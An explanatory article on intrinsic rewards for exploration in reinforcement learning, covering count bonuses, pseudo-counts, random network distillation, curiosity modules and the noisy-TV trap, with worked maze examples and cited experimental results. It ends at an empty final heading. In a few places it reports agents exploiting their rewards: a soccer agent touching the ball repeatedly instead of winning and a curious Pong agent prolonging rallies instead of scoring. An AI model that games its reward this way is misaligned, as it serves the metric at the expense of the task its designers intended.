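# Intrinsic reward from novelty and prediction error, and how forgetting and decay limit exploration

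## Why an agent needs a reward for exploring

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Usually the reward comes from a task, such as a point for winning the game or reaching the exit. An intrinsic reward is one the program computes from its own experience. Designers add one so that the program will try new things. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires that the computation use only what the program observes during its lifetime, and no hidden facts about its surroundings. Most intrinsic rewards are given for unfamiliar situations or wrong predictions. A program that earns reward by exploring may have little to make it stop, and the mechanisms that could stop it limit quite different things.

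### A maze of twenty rooms

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. For example, an environment might consist of twenty rooms in a row with a goal room at the far end. Each room has four doors. One leads to the next room, and the other three lead back to room 1. The right door differs from room to room but never changes over time, and it is unmarked.

The agent's state is its current situation, which here is the room number. Its actions are going through each of the four doors. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one. The task reward is 1 for entering the goal room and 0 for every other move. An episode is one run through the task, starting in room 1 and lasting up to 20 moves. The goal is exactly 20 doors away, so an agent that takes one wrong door can't reach it in that episode.

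The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over time, but most algorithms give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for this: discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, and it favours quicker routes. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 when it is seventeen away. The goal of the maze is worth 0.82 from room 1 with the same γ, but only 0.12 with γ = 0.9. The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect from that state onward. Many algorithms learn by estimating these values and choosing actions that lead to high ones.

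### Why random choice fails

Until the agent first reaches the goal, every reward it receives is zero, so its estimates give it no reason to choose one door over another. Murphy calls a reward sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions. Reinforcement learning works very well with dense rewards, as Belikov notes, but gets stuck with sparse ones.

The simplest remedy is to act at random some of the time. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε, and a random action with probability ε. This does not help in the maze, because all actions still have the same estimated value and the agent can do no better than choose at random every time. With four options at each step, its chance of picking 20 correct doors in a row is (1/4)^20, or about one in 1.1 trillion. At a thousand episodes a second, the first success would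 take about 35 years on average.

The number reaches a trillion because mistakes undo earlier progress and the chain is long. If a wrong door left the agent where it was, and episodes had no time limit, each room would take four tries on average, and random choice would reach the goal in about 80 moves. With three rooms instead of twenty, one random episode in 64 would succeed, so random choice would be good enough.

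An agent that kept a record of the doors it had tried would do far better. The maze has 60 wrong doors. If the agent never repeats a known mistake, every failed episode rules out at least one of them, so it fails at most 60 times. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) calls this directed exploration because it uses what the agent has learned about where it has been, whereas undirected exploration relies on chance alone.

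The standard demonstration of the gap is the deep sea task from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017). A diver crosses an N-by-N grid with two actions per cell and reaches a chest only by making the correct choice every time. Random choice needs 2^N episodes on average, which is over a quadrillion for N = 50. A diver who learns from each cell and heads for unexplored parts of the grid needs about (N + 1)/2 episodes, or roughly 26 for N = 50. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) made the task a benchmark whose score is the share of runs that learn in fewer than the 2^N episodes expected of random choice.

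These are worst cases, designed to make random exploration fail. It also does poorly in a more ordinary maze, though the result is less extreme. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) compared several exploration rules in a 50-by-50 grid with the best reward in the far corner and half as much in two other corners. With ε-greedy exploration, none of 20 runs learned to earn at least 95 percent of the best possible reward at ε = 0.2, and 4 of 20 did at ε = 0.4. With a bonus for actions not tried recently, 19 of 20 did. At a stricter standard of 99.8 percent, 9 runs succeeded with the bonus, compared with 4 at ε = 0.4.

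People do not search at random either. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) put twelve participants in a maze of pictures much like the one above, with ten states, four actions in each, and three trap states that led back toward the start. Participants took 118 actions on average to find the goal, whereas random choice would take about 10,000. They got better at avoiding the traps even before first reaching the goal, with no feedback to tell them they were improving. In the models that Xu and colleagues fitted to these choices, attraction to rarely seen pictures explained the search better than attraction to surprise or uncertainty did. The sample is small, but it is large enough to show a nearly hundredfold difference from random search.

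### Adding a second reward

A designer could also make the task reward denser by rewarding the agent for each room it gets through. That requires knowing the route in advance, which is often what the agent is supposed to find. It can also backfire. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. A designer can construct the extra rewards so that they provably change the total reward only by a constant, but the designer still needs some idea of which states are good.

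An intrinsic reward asks for less. The designer needs no knowledge of where the goal is, only a formula that pays for unfamiliarity or for error. The agent then learns from the sum

r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

where r_task is the task reward, r_intrinsic the intrinsic reward, and the bonus weight β sets how much the second counts against the first. *MIME* (2020) gives the same sum, with a different letter for the weight, and the same motive: when almost every task reward is zero, the task alone provides nothing to train on.

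Suppose the agent gets an intrinsic reward of 1 the first time it enters each room in the maze. With β = 0.1, a new room is worth a tenth of the goal. This gives the agent something to learn from in its first episode, and the goal dominates once there are no new rooms left. With β = 10, a new room is worth ten goals, and in a larger maze the agent could pass up the goal while unvisited rooms remained.

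No single weight on the exploration bonus suits every task. *PC-MLP* (2021) used a weight of 1 in two kinds of environment. That weight was too small in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak motor must get out of a valley and is penalized for using the motor. The agent stayed near its starting point to save fuel. The same weight was too large in tasks with dense reward, where the agent explored too much to do the task well. In those tasks, a weight of 0.1 worked better than no bonus.

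Machine learning agents usually add the two rewards together, but an agent that does this cannot turn down its exploration without relearning its values. In *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a review of the neuroscience, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023) argue that people switch between seeking reward and seeking information faster than a single sum allows. They favour models that learn a separate policy for each reward and mix the policies only when choosing an action.

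### Novelty and surprise

Novelty is how rarely the agent has met a situation before. The agent's model is whatever it uses to predict what an action will lead to, and surprise, or prediction error, is how far an observation departs from that prediction. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) uses the terms this way, tying novelty to rarely encountered states and surprise to errors in predicting the next state. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

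Xu and colleagues give an example of novelty without surprise. Your flatmate tells you that the fridge is going away for repair, and you come home to a kitchen with no fridge, which you have never seen before but fully expected. Their experiment included surprise without novelty. After five episodes, they swapped two of the pictures in the maze without telling the participants, who knew both pictures well by then but now saw them in the wrong places.

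Novelty depends on how often something has occurred overall, while surprise depends on how likely it was given what came just before. In an example from the review by Modirshanechi and colleagues, the letters AAABAAAB repeat forever. B makes up only a quarter of the sequence, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict each B with certainty. In a random sequence with the same proportions, B is just as rare, but nobody can predict when it will appear. If we measure both quantities as minus the base-2 logarithm of a probability, B has a novelty of 2 bits in either sequence, while its surprise is 0 bits in the first and 2 bits in the second.

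Xu and colleagues define the novelty of a state as −log[(C + 1)/(t + 11)], where C is the number of times the agent has visited the state, t is the number of steps so far, and 11 is the number of states in their maze. Because the formula depends on how frequently the agent visits, a state becomes more novel while the agent stays away, even though its visit count stays the same. For example, a state with five visits is more novel after 500 steps than after five. Rewards that use the raw count, such as the count bonus, rise while the agent is away only if the count itself decays.

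### Ignorance and noise

An agent can fail to predict something because it has not learned it yet, or because there is nothing to learn. An untried door in the maze is a case of ignorance, because the agent can learn where it leads by trying it once. If a screen in room 5 shows a random digit from 0 to 9 each time the agent enters, the agent can learn how often each digit appears in a few hundred visits. After that its forecast cannot improve, but it will still guess the next digit correctly only one time in ten. The remaining uncertainty, about 3.3 bits per visit, is irreducible noise.

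At first, the agent predicts both the door and the screen badly, so it can't tell them apart. It can distinguish them only by how its prediction error changes over time, and even that depends partly on the agent. If a formula generates the digits, they are learnable in principle, but an agent whose model is too small to capture the formula will predict them no better than rolls of a fair die.

How an agent responds to randomness depends on what it is rewarded for. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated agents in a maze of 61 states, 50 of which formed a random region where most moves led to an arbitrary other state in the region. Agents rewarded for information gain, meaning how much they reduced their uncertainty about which world they were in, eventually stopped seeking out the region. Agents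 rewarded for novelty or surprise kept going back, a failure known as the noisy-TV problem.

### What "limited exploration" can mean

A limit on exploration can apply to the total amount of exploring an agent does, the rate at which it keeps exploring, or its range, meaning the number of distinct places it keeps visiting over the long run. A mechanism may limit one of these without limiting the others.

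If each room gives an intrinsic reward of 1 on the first entry and nothing afterwards, the agent can collect at most 21, counting the goal room, and its reason to explore then disappears. Until then, the reward gives it a reason to enter every room. The fact that exploration must eventually end therefore wouldn't keep the agent out of a particular room, such as room 12.

The rate is the share of moves that are exploratory. Under ε-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1, one move in ten is random for as long as the agent runs, so the total number of random moves has no bound. Designers often lower ε over time, but the total can still grow without bound even if the rate falls to zero. If ε is 1/t at step t, the expected number of random moves is about 14 after a million steps and 28 after a trillion, and it keeps growing.

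People can also keep exploring at a steady rate when in theory they should slow down. In a 2025 experiment, Modirshanechi and colleagues told participants that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but arranged that they would find only one. The 21 people whose goal paid 2 francs spent as long searching in the fifth episode as in the second, much of it in the random region. Four episodes are too few to show whether they would eventually have stopped. But most participants could draw much of the route to the goal afterwards, so poor knowledge of the maze does not readily explain the search.

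Range is separate from both, and a large range does not show that an agent is exploring. An agent that has mastered the maze and walks straight to the goal every time passes through all 21 rooms without exploring. Conversely, an agent may circle through rooms 1 to 5 indefinitely because its record of each room has faded by the time it returns, so the room counts as new again. Its exploration never ends or slows, yet it covers only five rooms. Fading records alone would not keep it there, because room 6, which it has never entered, gives at least as much intrinsic reward as a half-forgotten room 2. The agent stays in its circuit only if room 6 is also harder to reach, as it is in this maze, where three of the four doors in room 5 lead back to the start.

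## Rewarding rarely visited states

The simplest way to pay for novelty is to keep count and pay less each time. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one, the count bonus is

r_intrinsic = 1/√N(s)

The agent receives an intrinsic reward of 1 on its first visit to a state, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. To calculate the reward, it needs only a table with one number per state.

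### Where the square root comes from

The formula comes from the statistics of averages. Suppose a gambler has played a slot machine n times, with payoffs between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average payoff lies within a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the machine's true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. Four times as many plays halve the margin. For δ = 0.05, it is 0.68 after 4 plays and 0.14 after 100. Interval estimation adds the margin to the average and plays the machine with the highest total. Either that machine is good, or its margin is wide and playing it will narrow it.

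Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this idea to problems where actions lead to new states. For each state s and action a, their algorithm MBIE-EB keeps a count n(s,a), the average reward R̂(s,a), and the share T̂(s′|s,a) of tries that led to each next state s′. It then solves

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a)

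where the sum runs over next states and the maximum over the actions available there. The agent takes the action with the highest Q. The first two terms are the ordinary estimate of what the action is worth, and the third is the bonus. Since each Q contains the Q of the states that follow, a bonus on a little-used door in room 12 also raises the value of the doors that lead to room 12. The agent can therefore plan a trip to the edge of what it knows.

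Strehl and Littman proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this agent acts within ε of the best possible value on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that limit is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) for S states and A actions. Doubling the number of rooms in the maze quadruples the limit, whereas random choice would need the square of the number of episodes it needed before. The bound is useless as a forecast, though, because with 20 rooms, four doors, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 it comes to about 10¹⁸ steps, far more than random choice needs in the same maze. The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent will fall short, since it may reach some region late and have to learn it then.

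A bonus of 1/n fades too fast. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus bounded by β/n can give a guarantee of this kind. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) used this result to argue for the square root. After 100 plays, a bonus of 1/n is down to 0.01, while the margin of error above is still 0.14, so an agent that had bad luck with a good action could abandon it permanently.

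Later agents mostly dropped the confidence intervals and kept 1/√N as an added reward, often counting states instead of state-action pairs. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this version in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. When the agent received its surroundings as a compact grid code, it learned faster with the count bonus than with the other three intrinsic rewards they compared. The bonus did poorly in most of the worlds when the agent received colour images instead. The agent had to convert each image to a short code and count the codes, which missed the details that mattered.

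### Counting states that never repeat

In a video game, the screen is seldom exactly the same twice, so almost every visit count stays at 0 or 1 and every screen seems equally new. Radji and Maillard (2026) point out in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* that where positions vary continuously, the probability of returning to exactly the same state can be zero. The agent therefore needs some way to treat a state as familiar when it resembles earlier ones.

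Bellemare and colleagues get this from a density model, which is a program that assigns a probability to each possible observation on the basis of the observations so far. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to an observation x, and let ρ′ be the probability it gives to x after training on one more sighting of it. If the model were a plain table of counts, with N sightings of x among n observations, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). The pseudo-count N̂ is the number that makes the same relations hold for any density model:

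ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

There are two equations and two unknowns. Substituting N̂ = ρn̂ into the second gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

A table that has recorded x twice in 100 observations has ρ = 0.02 and ρ′ = 3/101, and the formula returns exactly 2. A model trained on many similar screens, but never on x, might have ρ = 0.01 and ρ′ = 0.012, which gives a pseudo-count of about 4.9 and a bonus of 0.45. If one observation of x instead raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the pseudo-count would be only 0.11. A big increase means that the model learned a lot from that observation, so x counts as new.

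The formula works only if seeing x once more never lowers its probability, since the pseudo-count would then be negative. The model's learning must also slow down over time, a condition that *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) stresses for neural networks. If the model instead moves every probability a fixed fraction α of the way toward the latest observation, n̂ equals (1 − α)/α however long the agent has run. With α = 0.01, no pseudo-count can exceed 99 and the bonus never drops below 0.1. Such a model in effect keeps a decayed count, with a forgetting factor of 1 − α.

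Bellemare and colleagues checked the method on the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, since the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. But both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between them didn't match the true ratio, so pseudo-counts are better for ranking states by familiarity than for measuring how familiar each state is.

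A ranking was enough for exploration. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with 24 trap-filled rooms on its first level, and most earlier agents had scored close to zero on it. With a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), the agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 rooms. One run reached 6,600 points. In a test on 60 Atari games with a different learning algorithm, the number of games in which the agent failed to do at least 50 percent better than random play fell from 15 to 10. Later work changed the density model. One variant in the survey by Amin and colleagues estimates density from features of the observation.

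### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, did away with the density model. Their method, RND for short, uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). These numbers mean nothing in themselves. The predictor network trains on the observations the agent meets and learns to output the same numbers. The bonus is the squared copying error:

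r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f̂(x) is the predictor's output. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those in their training data, so a large error suggests that the agent has seen little like x before.

Burda and colleagues tested the effect without an agent, using images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on unseen examples of the other digit. The error was lower when the training data held more examples of that digit. The bonus would vanish if the predictor worked out the target network from its outputs and copied it even on inputs it had never seen. A perfect learner could do this, but ordinary training did not generalize that well in the digit test.

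RND's intrinsic reward is a prediction error, but the agent predicts a fixed function of its current observation rather than anything about the next one. The random-digit screen in room 5 is therefore not much of a problem, because it shows only ten pictures and the copying error for all ten soon falls. A screen full of static is more of a problem, because every frame is a new picture.

The copying error can fade much faster than the count bonus of 1/√N. If a predictor has a separate entry for each room and closes a tenth of the remaining gap on every visit, its squared error falls to 12 percent of its initial value after ten visits and to 1 percent after 22. The count bonus takes 10,000 visits to fall to 1 percent. In a real network, predictions for different rooms share weights, so visiting one room also lowers the error for similar rooms, and training on new rooms can undo what the network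 learned about old ones.

Burda and colleagues tested RND on six Atari games with sparse rewards. The table gives the learning algorithm's average final score with and without the bonus, the best earlier result, and the average human score.

| Game | With RND | No bonus | Earlier best | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
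| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

The Montezuma score was a landmark in 2018 because, as far as Burda and colleagues knew, no earlier method had beaten the average human there without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Agents with no task reward still found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. But most of these experiments ran for about 2 billion frames, roughly forty times as many as the pseudo-count agent needed to reach 15 rooms, so the scores do not show that RND is the better measure of novelty. The bonus made little or no difference in three of the six games.

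RND also failed at a kind of exploration that requires planning. The last room of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge lies behind two locked doors, and the level has only four keys for six doors. The agent has to leave easier doors shut to save two keys for the end. Opening an easy door immediately gives the agent points and new things to see, and it only rarely happened to save the keys it needed.

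### How RND compares today

RND remains a common baseline. *Adventurer* (2025) chose it because it outperforms other methods that only estimate novelty on most tasks, though not all. Not every task needs such a method. Kayal and colleagues cite an evaluation by Taiga and others on Atari games in which neither RND nor pseudo-counts outperformed ε-greedy exploration. This is probably because ε-greedy explores well enough in a large share of Atari games. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) found that RND and two other intrinsic rewards could slow learning in an environment with dense rewards.

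Where exploration is hard, results depend on the task. Radji and Maillard compared RND with three other bonuses on control problems, simulated robots, mazes and miniature Atari games, with 32 runs each. Their own bonus, which matched or exceeded RND, also uses random features but replaces the trained predictor with a formula for information gain. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a bonus for errors in predicting the results of actions consistently did better than RND on MiniGrid tasks where the agent must find a key to open a door.

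The comparison least favorable to RND is in *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven intrinsic rewards on twelve tasks, using the same learning agent and no task reward. In a maze that a four-legged robot had to learn to walk through, the RND agent never got beyond the area around its starting point. In three MiniGrid tasks with a random distractor added, it almost never succeeded. But on a task with a small set of objects to manipulate, it covered every configuration sooner than the new method proposed in the paper. Some of RND's weakness may come from pairing it with an agent that learns from imagined sequences of about 15 steps, which is quite different from the setting Burda and colleagues designed RND for.

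RND has also been used to train language models. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with a novelty bonus for correct solutions, using separate explorer models. The average score on five test sets was 48.9 with RND, 48.1 and 47.4 with two other measures of novelty, and 47.3 for ordinary training with four times as many steps. Adding a novelty bonus directly to the ordinary reward made results worse. The gaps between the three measures are small and come from a single model, so how the bonus enters training may matter more than how novelty is measured.

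### The arithmetic of familiarity

All these bonuses shrink as the agent gets to know its world. For the count bonus we can work out how quickly. An agent that visits one state n times collects

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n

because each term 1/√k is at most 2(√k − √(k − 1)), and those differences add up to 2√n. Now let the agent take T steps in a world of S states. The sum of 2√n over all states is largest when the visits are spread evenly, with T/S visits to each. The total bonus is therefore at most

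S · 2√(T/S) = 2√(ST)

and the average per step is at most 2√(S/T). With 100 states, that is 0.2 per step over 10,000 steps and 0.02 over a million. The bound is close to what an agent can really collect. With perfectly even visits the averages are 0.186 and 0.0199.

The total bonus has no ceiling, since 2√(ST) keeps growing with T, but the average bonus per move falls toward zero, so a steady task reward eventually outweighs it. An agent that knows the way through the twenty-room maze receives a task reward of 1 every 20 moves, or 0.05 per move. With 21 states and β = 0.1, the average bonus must fall below 0.05 within 336 moves. With β 100 times larger, at 10, this can take up to 3.4 million moves, which is 10,000 times as long.

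Designers want the bonus to fade, but not too soon. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a bonus that persists sends the agent back to places it already understands and can bias its final policy. Radji and Maillard update their record of visited states with only one state in 16, mainly to keep the bonus from vanishing before the agent has finished exploring.

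A fading bonus stops driving an agent's behavior only if the agent has a task reward to pursue instead. Without one, only the relative size of the bonuses matters. Dividing all of them by a thousand leaves the best policy unchanged, so the agent keeps seeking out the least visited states even as the bonuses shrink. Burda and colleagues saw something like this in Montezuma's Revenge. Once the agent had collected the points it knew how to get reliably, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience.

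The bound is useful only if S is finite and the agent runs for long enough. An agent can collect at most 1 per step, or T in T steps, and 2√(ST) is smaller than T only when T exceeds 4S. In a world of a million rooms, the bound therefore adds no information for the first four million steps. In a world with infinitely many rooms, it never does. An agent walking down an endless corridor enters a new room at every step and collects a bonus of 1 each time.

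Staying in familiar territory is worth much less than walking outward. After a million steps spread evenly over a territory of 100 rooms, each further visit gives a reward of about 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of a constant reward is 100 times that reward, so staying for good is worth about 1. Walking outward for good is worth 100 from the edge of the territory and at least 37 from a room 100 steps inside it. Staying would become the better choice only if the edge were more than 450 steps away.

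Resemblance can weaken this outward pull. If the rooms farther out look just like those at home, pseudo-counts and RND will treat them as familiar and give only a small bonus for visiting them. But the effect depends on appearance rather than distance, so any distant region that looked different would still draw the agent outward. Lowering β doesn't help either when there is no task reward, because it shrinks the bonuses at home and farther out by the same factor. Familiarity ends exploration only where the agent can run out of new things to see. In an endless world, a count bonus alone gives it no reason to slow down or stay within any territory.

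## Rewarding prediction error, and the trap of noise

A count bonus depends only on how often the agent has been somewhere. An agent can also earn intrinsic reward from its prediction errors. These errors shrink as the agent learns, so it should lose interest in a place once it can predict what happens there. But errors caused by irreducible noise don't shrink, so they can keep rewarding the agent and trap it.

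### Curious controllers

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this kind of reward in 1990. In his design, one neural network, the world model, learned to predict what the agent would observe next, and another, the controller, chose the agent's actions. The controller received a reward whenever the model's prediction was wrong.

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber expected rewarding prediction error to produce a cycle. The controller is rewarded for situations that the model predicts badly, so it brings them about again. Each repetition gives the model another example to learn from. As the model's predictions improve, the reward falls, and the controller gets "bored" and turns to parts of the world that the model still predicts badly. An extra output of the model estimates how large its error will be, so the controller can look for action sequences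 likely to end in a surprise. The controller learns from the curiosity reward as it does from any other reward, so the design needs no separate mechanism for exploring.

The same paper points out that this design has a problem when part of the world is inherently unpredictable. The model keeps making errors there, so the controller keeps receiving reward even though the model can't be expected to improve. Schmidhuber's later survey, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, says the first design "optimistically assumes" that the predictor will improve wherever its error is high. Both noise and limits on the predictor's computing power can break that assumption. His 1991 remedy was to reward learning progress instead of error.

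### The part of the error that stays

The squared error splits exactly into ignorance and irreducible noise. Let y be the outcome of an action, μ the true average outcome and ŷ the model's prediction. The error y − ŷ is the sum of μ − ŷ and y − μ. If we square this sum and average over outcomes, the cross term vanishes, because y equals μ on average. That leaves

E[(y − ŷ)²] = (μ − ŷ)² + Var(y)

The first term is the model's ignorance, which falls to zero as the prediction approaches the true average, provided the model is powerful enough to represent that average. The second is the noise, measured by the variance of the outcome. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses the standard terms, epistemic uncertainty for the ignorance and aleatoric uncertainty for the noise.

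Suppose an agent can either walk down a corridor or flip a coin. The corridor is fully predictable once learned, and the agent's squared error on its nth visit is 0.9^n. The coin comes up 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the best prediction is 0.5. That prediction is always off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every flip.

| Visit | Reward from the corridor | Reward from the coin |
|---|---|---|
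| 1 | 0.900 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 0.254 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 0.229 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.25 |

From the 14th visit on, the coin gives a larger reward than the corridor. An agent that picks the larger reward then leaves the corridor for good, with almost a quarter of the initial error remaining. The corridor's rewards total 9 even if the agent visits it forever, and 36 coin flips give the same total. A less random coin only delays the switch. If it came up 1 nine times out of ten, its variance would be 0.09, and its reward would exceed the corridor's from the 23rd visit on.

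In a finite world, a steady task reward eventually exceeds a count bonus, whatever the bonus weight β. But it may never exceed the bonus for flipping the coin, which stays at 0.25β however often the agent has flipped it. If an agent that earns 0.05 per move in the twenty-room maze could flip a coin on every move instead, it would get more reward by flipping forever whenever β was above 0.2.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a 30 by 30 grid in which each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern that the agent's model can learn, while cells in the right half show a random pattern on every visit. The agent starts in the right half, and the test is how well its model predicts the left half's patterns after 35,000 steps.

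Agents that moved at random ended with an average error of 2.35, while agents rewarded for prediction error ended with 7.11. A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the rewarded agents' models had learned essentially nothing about the left half. These agents stopped going there within the first few thousand steps. They stopped so soon because a pattern the model has yet to learn produces about the same error as pure noise, so the right half gives more reward as soon as the model learns anything about the left.

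The grid is easy for an agent that moves at random, since it has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. Noise also doesn't explain every bad result, since agents with a count bonus, which ignores the pixels, ended with 5.59. RND, which static can mislead, did well with the agent's position as input (2.22) and badly with the pixels (6.84).

### The intrinsic curiosity module

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid the trap by changing what the agent predicts. They knew of the proposal to reward learning progress but saw no computationally feasible way to measure it. In their example of the problem, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so if it tries to predict every pixel, it stays curious about the leaves forever, even though they don't affect it.

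They divide everything that can change the agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), and things that do neither, like the leaves. Predictions should cover the first two and leave out the third. The intrinsic curiosity module attempts this with three neural networks:

- The encoder turns each observation s into a list of numbers φ(s), its features. In the original experiments, it reduced four consecutive small grayscale frames to 288 numbers.
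- The inverse model receives the features of two successive observations, φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}), and guesses which action a_t the agent took between them.
- The forward model receives φ(s_t) and a_t and predicts the features of the next observation. Its prediction is φ̂(s_{t+1}).

The intrinsic reward is the forward model's squared error, scaled by a constant η:

r_intrinsic = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

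The encoder trains together with the inverse model, so it learns to keep whatever features help identify the agent's action. Leaves don't help, because they move in the same way whatever the agent does. In the twenty-room maze, going from room 5 to room 6 shows which door the agent took, so the features should record the room number. They can leave out the random digit on the screen in room 5, because it doesn't help identify the door. Once the features leave out the digit, the forward model no longer has to predict it, so the digit adds nothing to the prediction error or the agent's reward.

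The inverse model also stops the encoder from turning every observation into the same 288 numbers. An encoder trained only to make the forward model accurate could do this, and the forward model would then always be right and the reward always zero. But the inverse model has to guess the action from the features, which is impossible if they are all identical. In training, the inverse model's error has a weight of 80 percent in the module's loss and the forward model's has 20 percent.

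However, guessing the action is only a rough proxy for what Pathak and colleagues wanted. A car driven by someone else can run the agent over, but its movements may be little help in guessing what the agent just did, so the features aren't guaranteed to include it.

The main test was a maze of nine rooms in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. The only task reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the shortest route took about 270 steps, the learning algorithm succeeded only with curiosity, whether the agent predicted features or raw pixels. From 350 steps away, only the full module worked, with a perfect score in two of the three runs each method was given.

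Pathak and colleagues then repeated the 270-step task with 40 percent of the image replaced by white noise. The full module still achieved a perfect score, while the agent that predicted pixels did much worse than before. They also tried random numbers as the curiosity reward, and none of those agents reached the goal. So the module did not succeed merely because it added a varying reward to a task with little other reward.

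An agent trained only on curiosity, with no task reward, learned to get through more than 30 percent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. On the third level, it covered an average distance of 319 without new training, but only 98 after further curiosity training there. It couldn't get past a hard spot and could already predict everything leading up to it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly decayed. Exploration can therefore end when the reward fades, even if most of the world is still unseen.

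### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested how well agents could learn from prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong and simulated robots. During training, the agents received neither the game score nor a signal for the end of an episode, because that signal can reveal information about the task. For example, in Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, an agent rewarded for every step it stays alive will score well. Without the signal, losing a life only returned the agents to the start of the game, which they avoided because they could already predict it.

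The study compared four sets of features. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Features from a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, did fairly well but were unstable. The other two were the inverse-model features and the outputs of a network with fixed random weights, similar to the target network in RND. Agents with inverse-model features outscored a random player in 75 percent of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70 percent. An appendix gives figures of 71 and 67 percent for most of the training period.

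A random player is easy to beat, but these agents did it without access to the score. Burda and colleagues suggest this worked because designers build games to keep showing players something new. In Breakout, for example, each hit scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. In Mario, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

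Curiosity did not reliably lead to high scores. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play. In Pong, the score levelled off while the games kept getting longer, because the agent kept the ball in play instead of trying to win. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

Random features worked nearly as well as learned ones on Atari, perhaps because the images are simple. Learned features seemed to transfer better to new environments. After training on Mario's first level, agents with either kind of feature had a head start on a similar-looking level, but only those with learned features had a head start on a level with different colours.

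### When the agent holds the remote control

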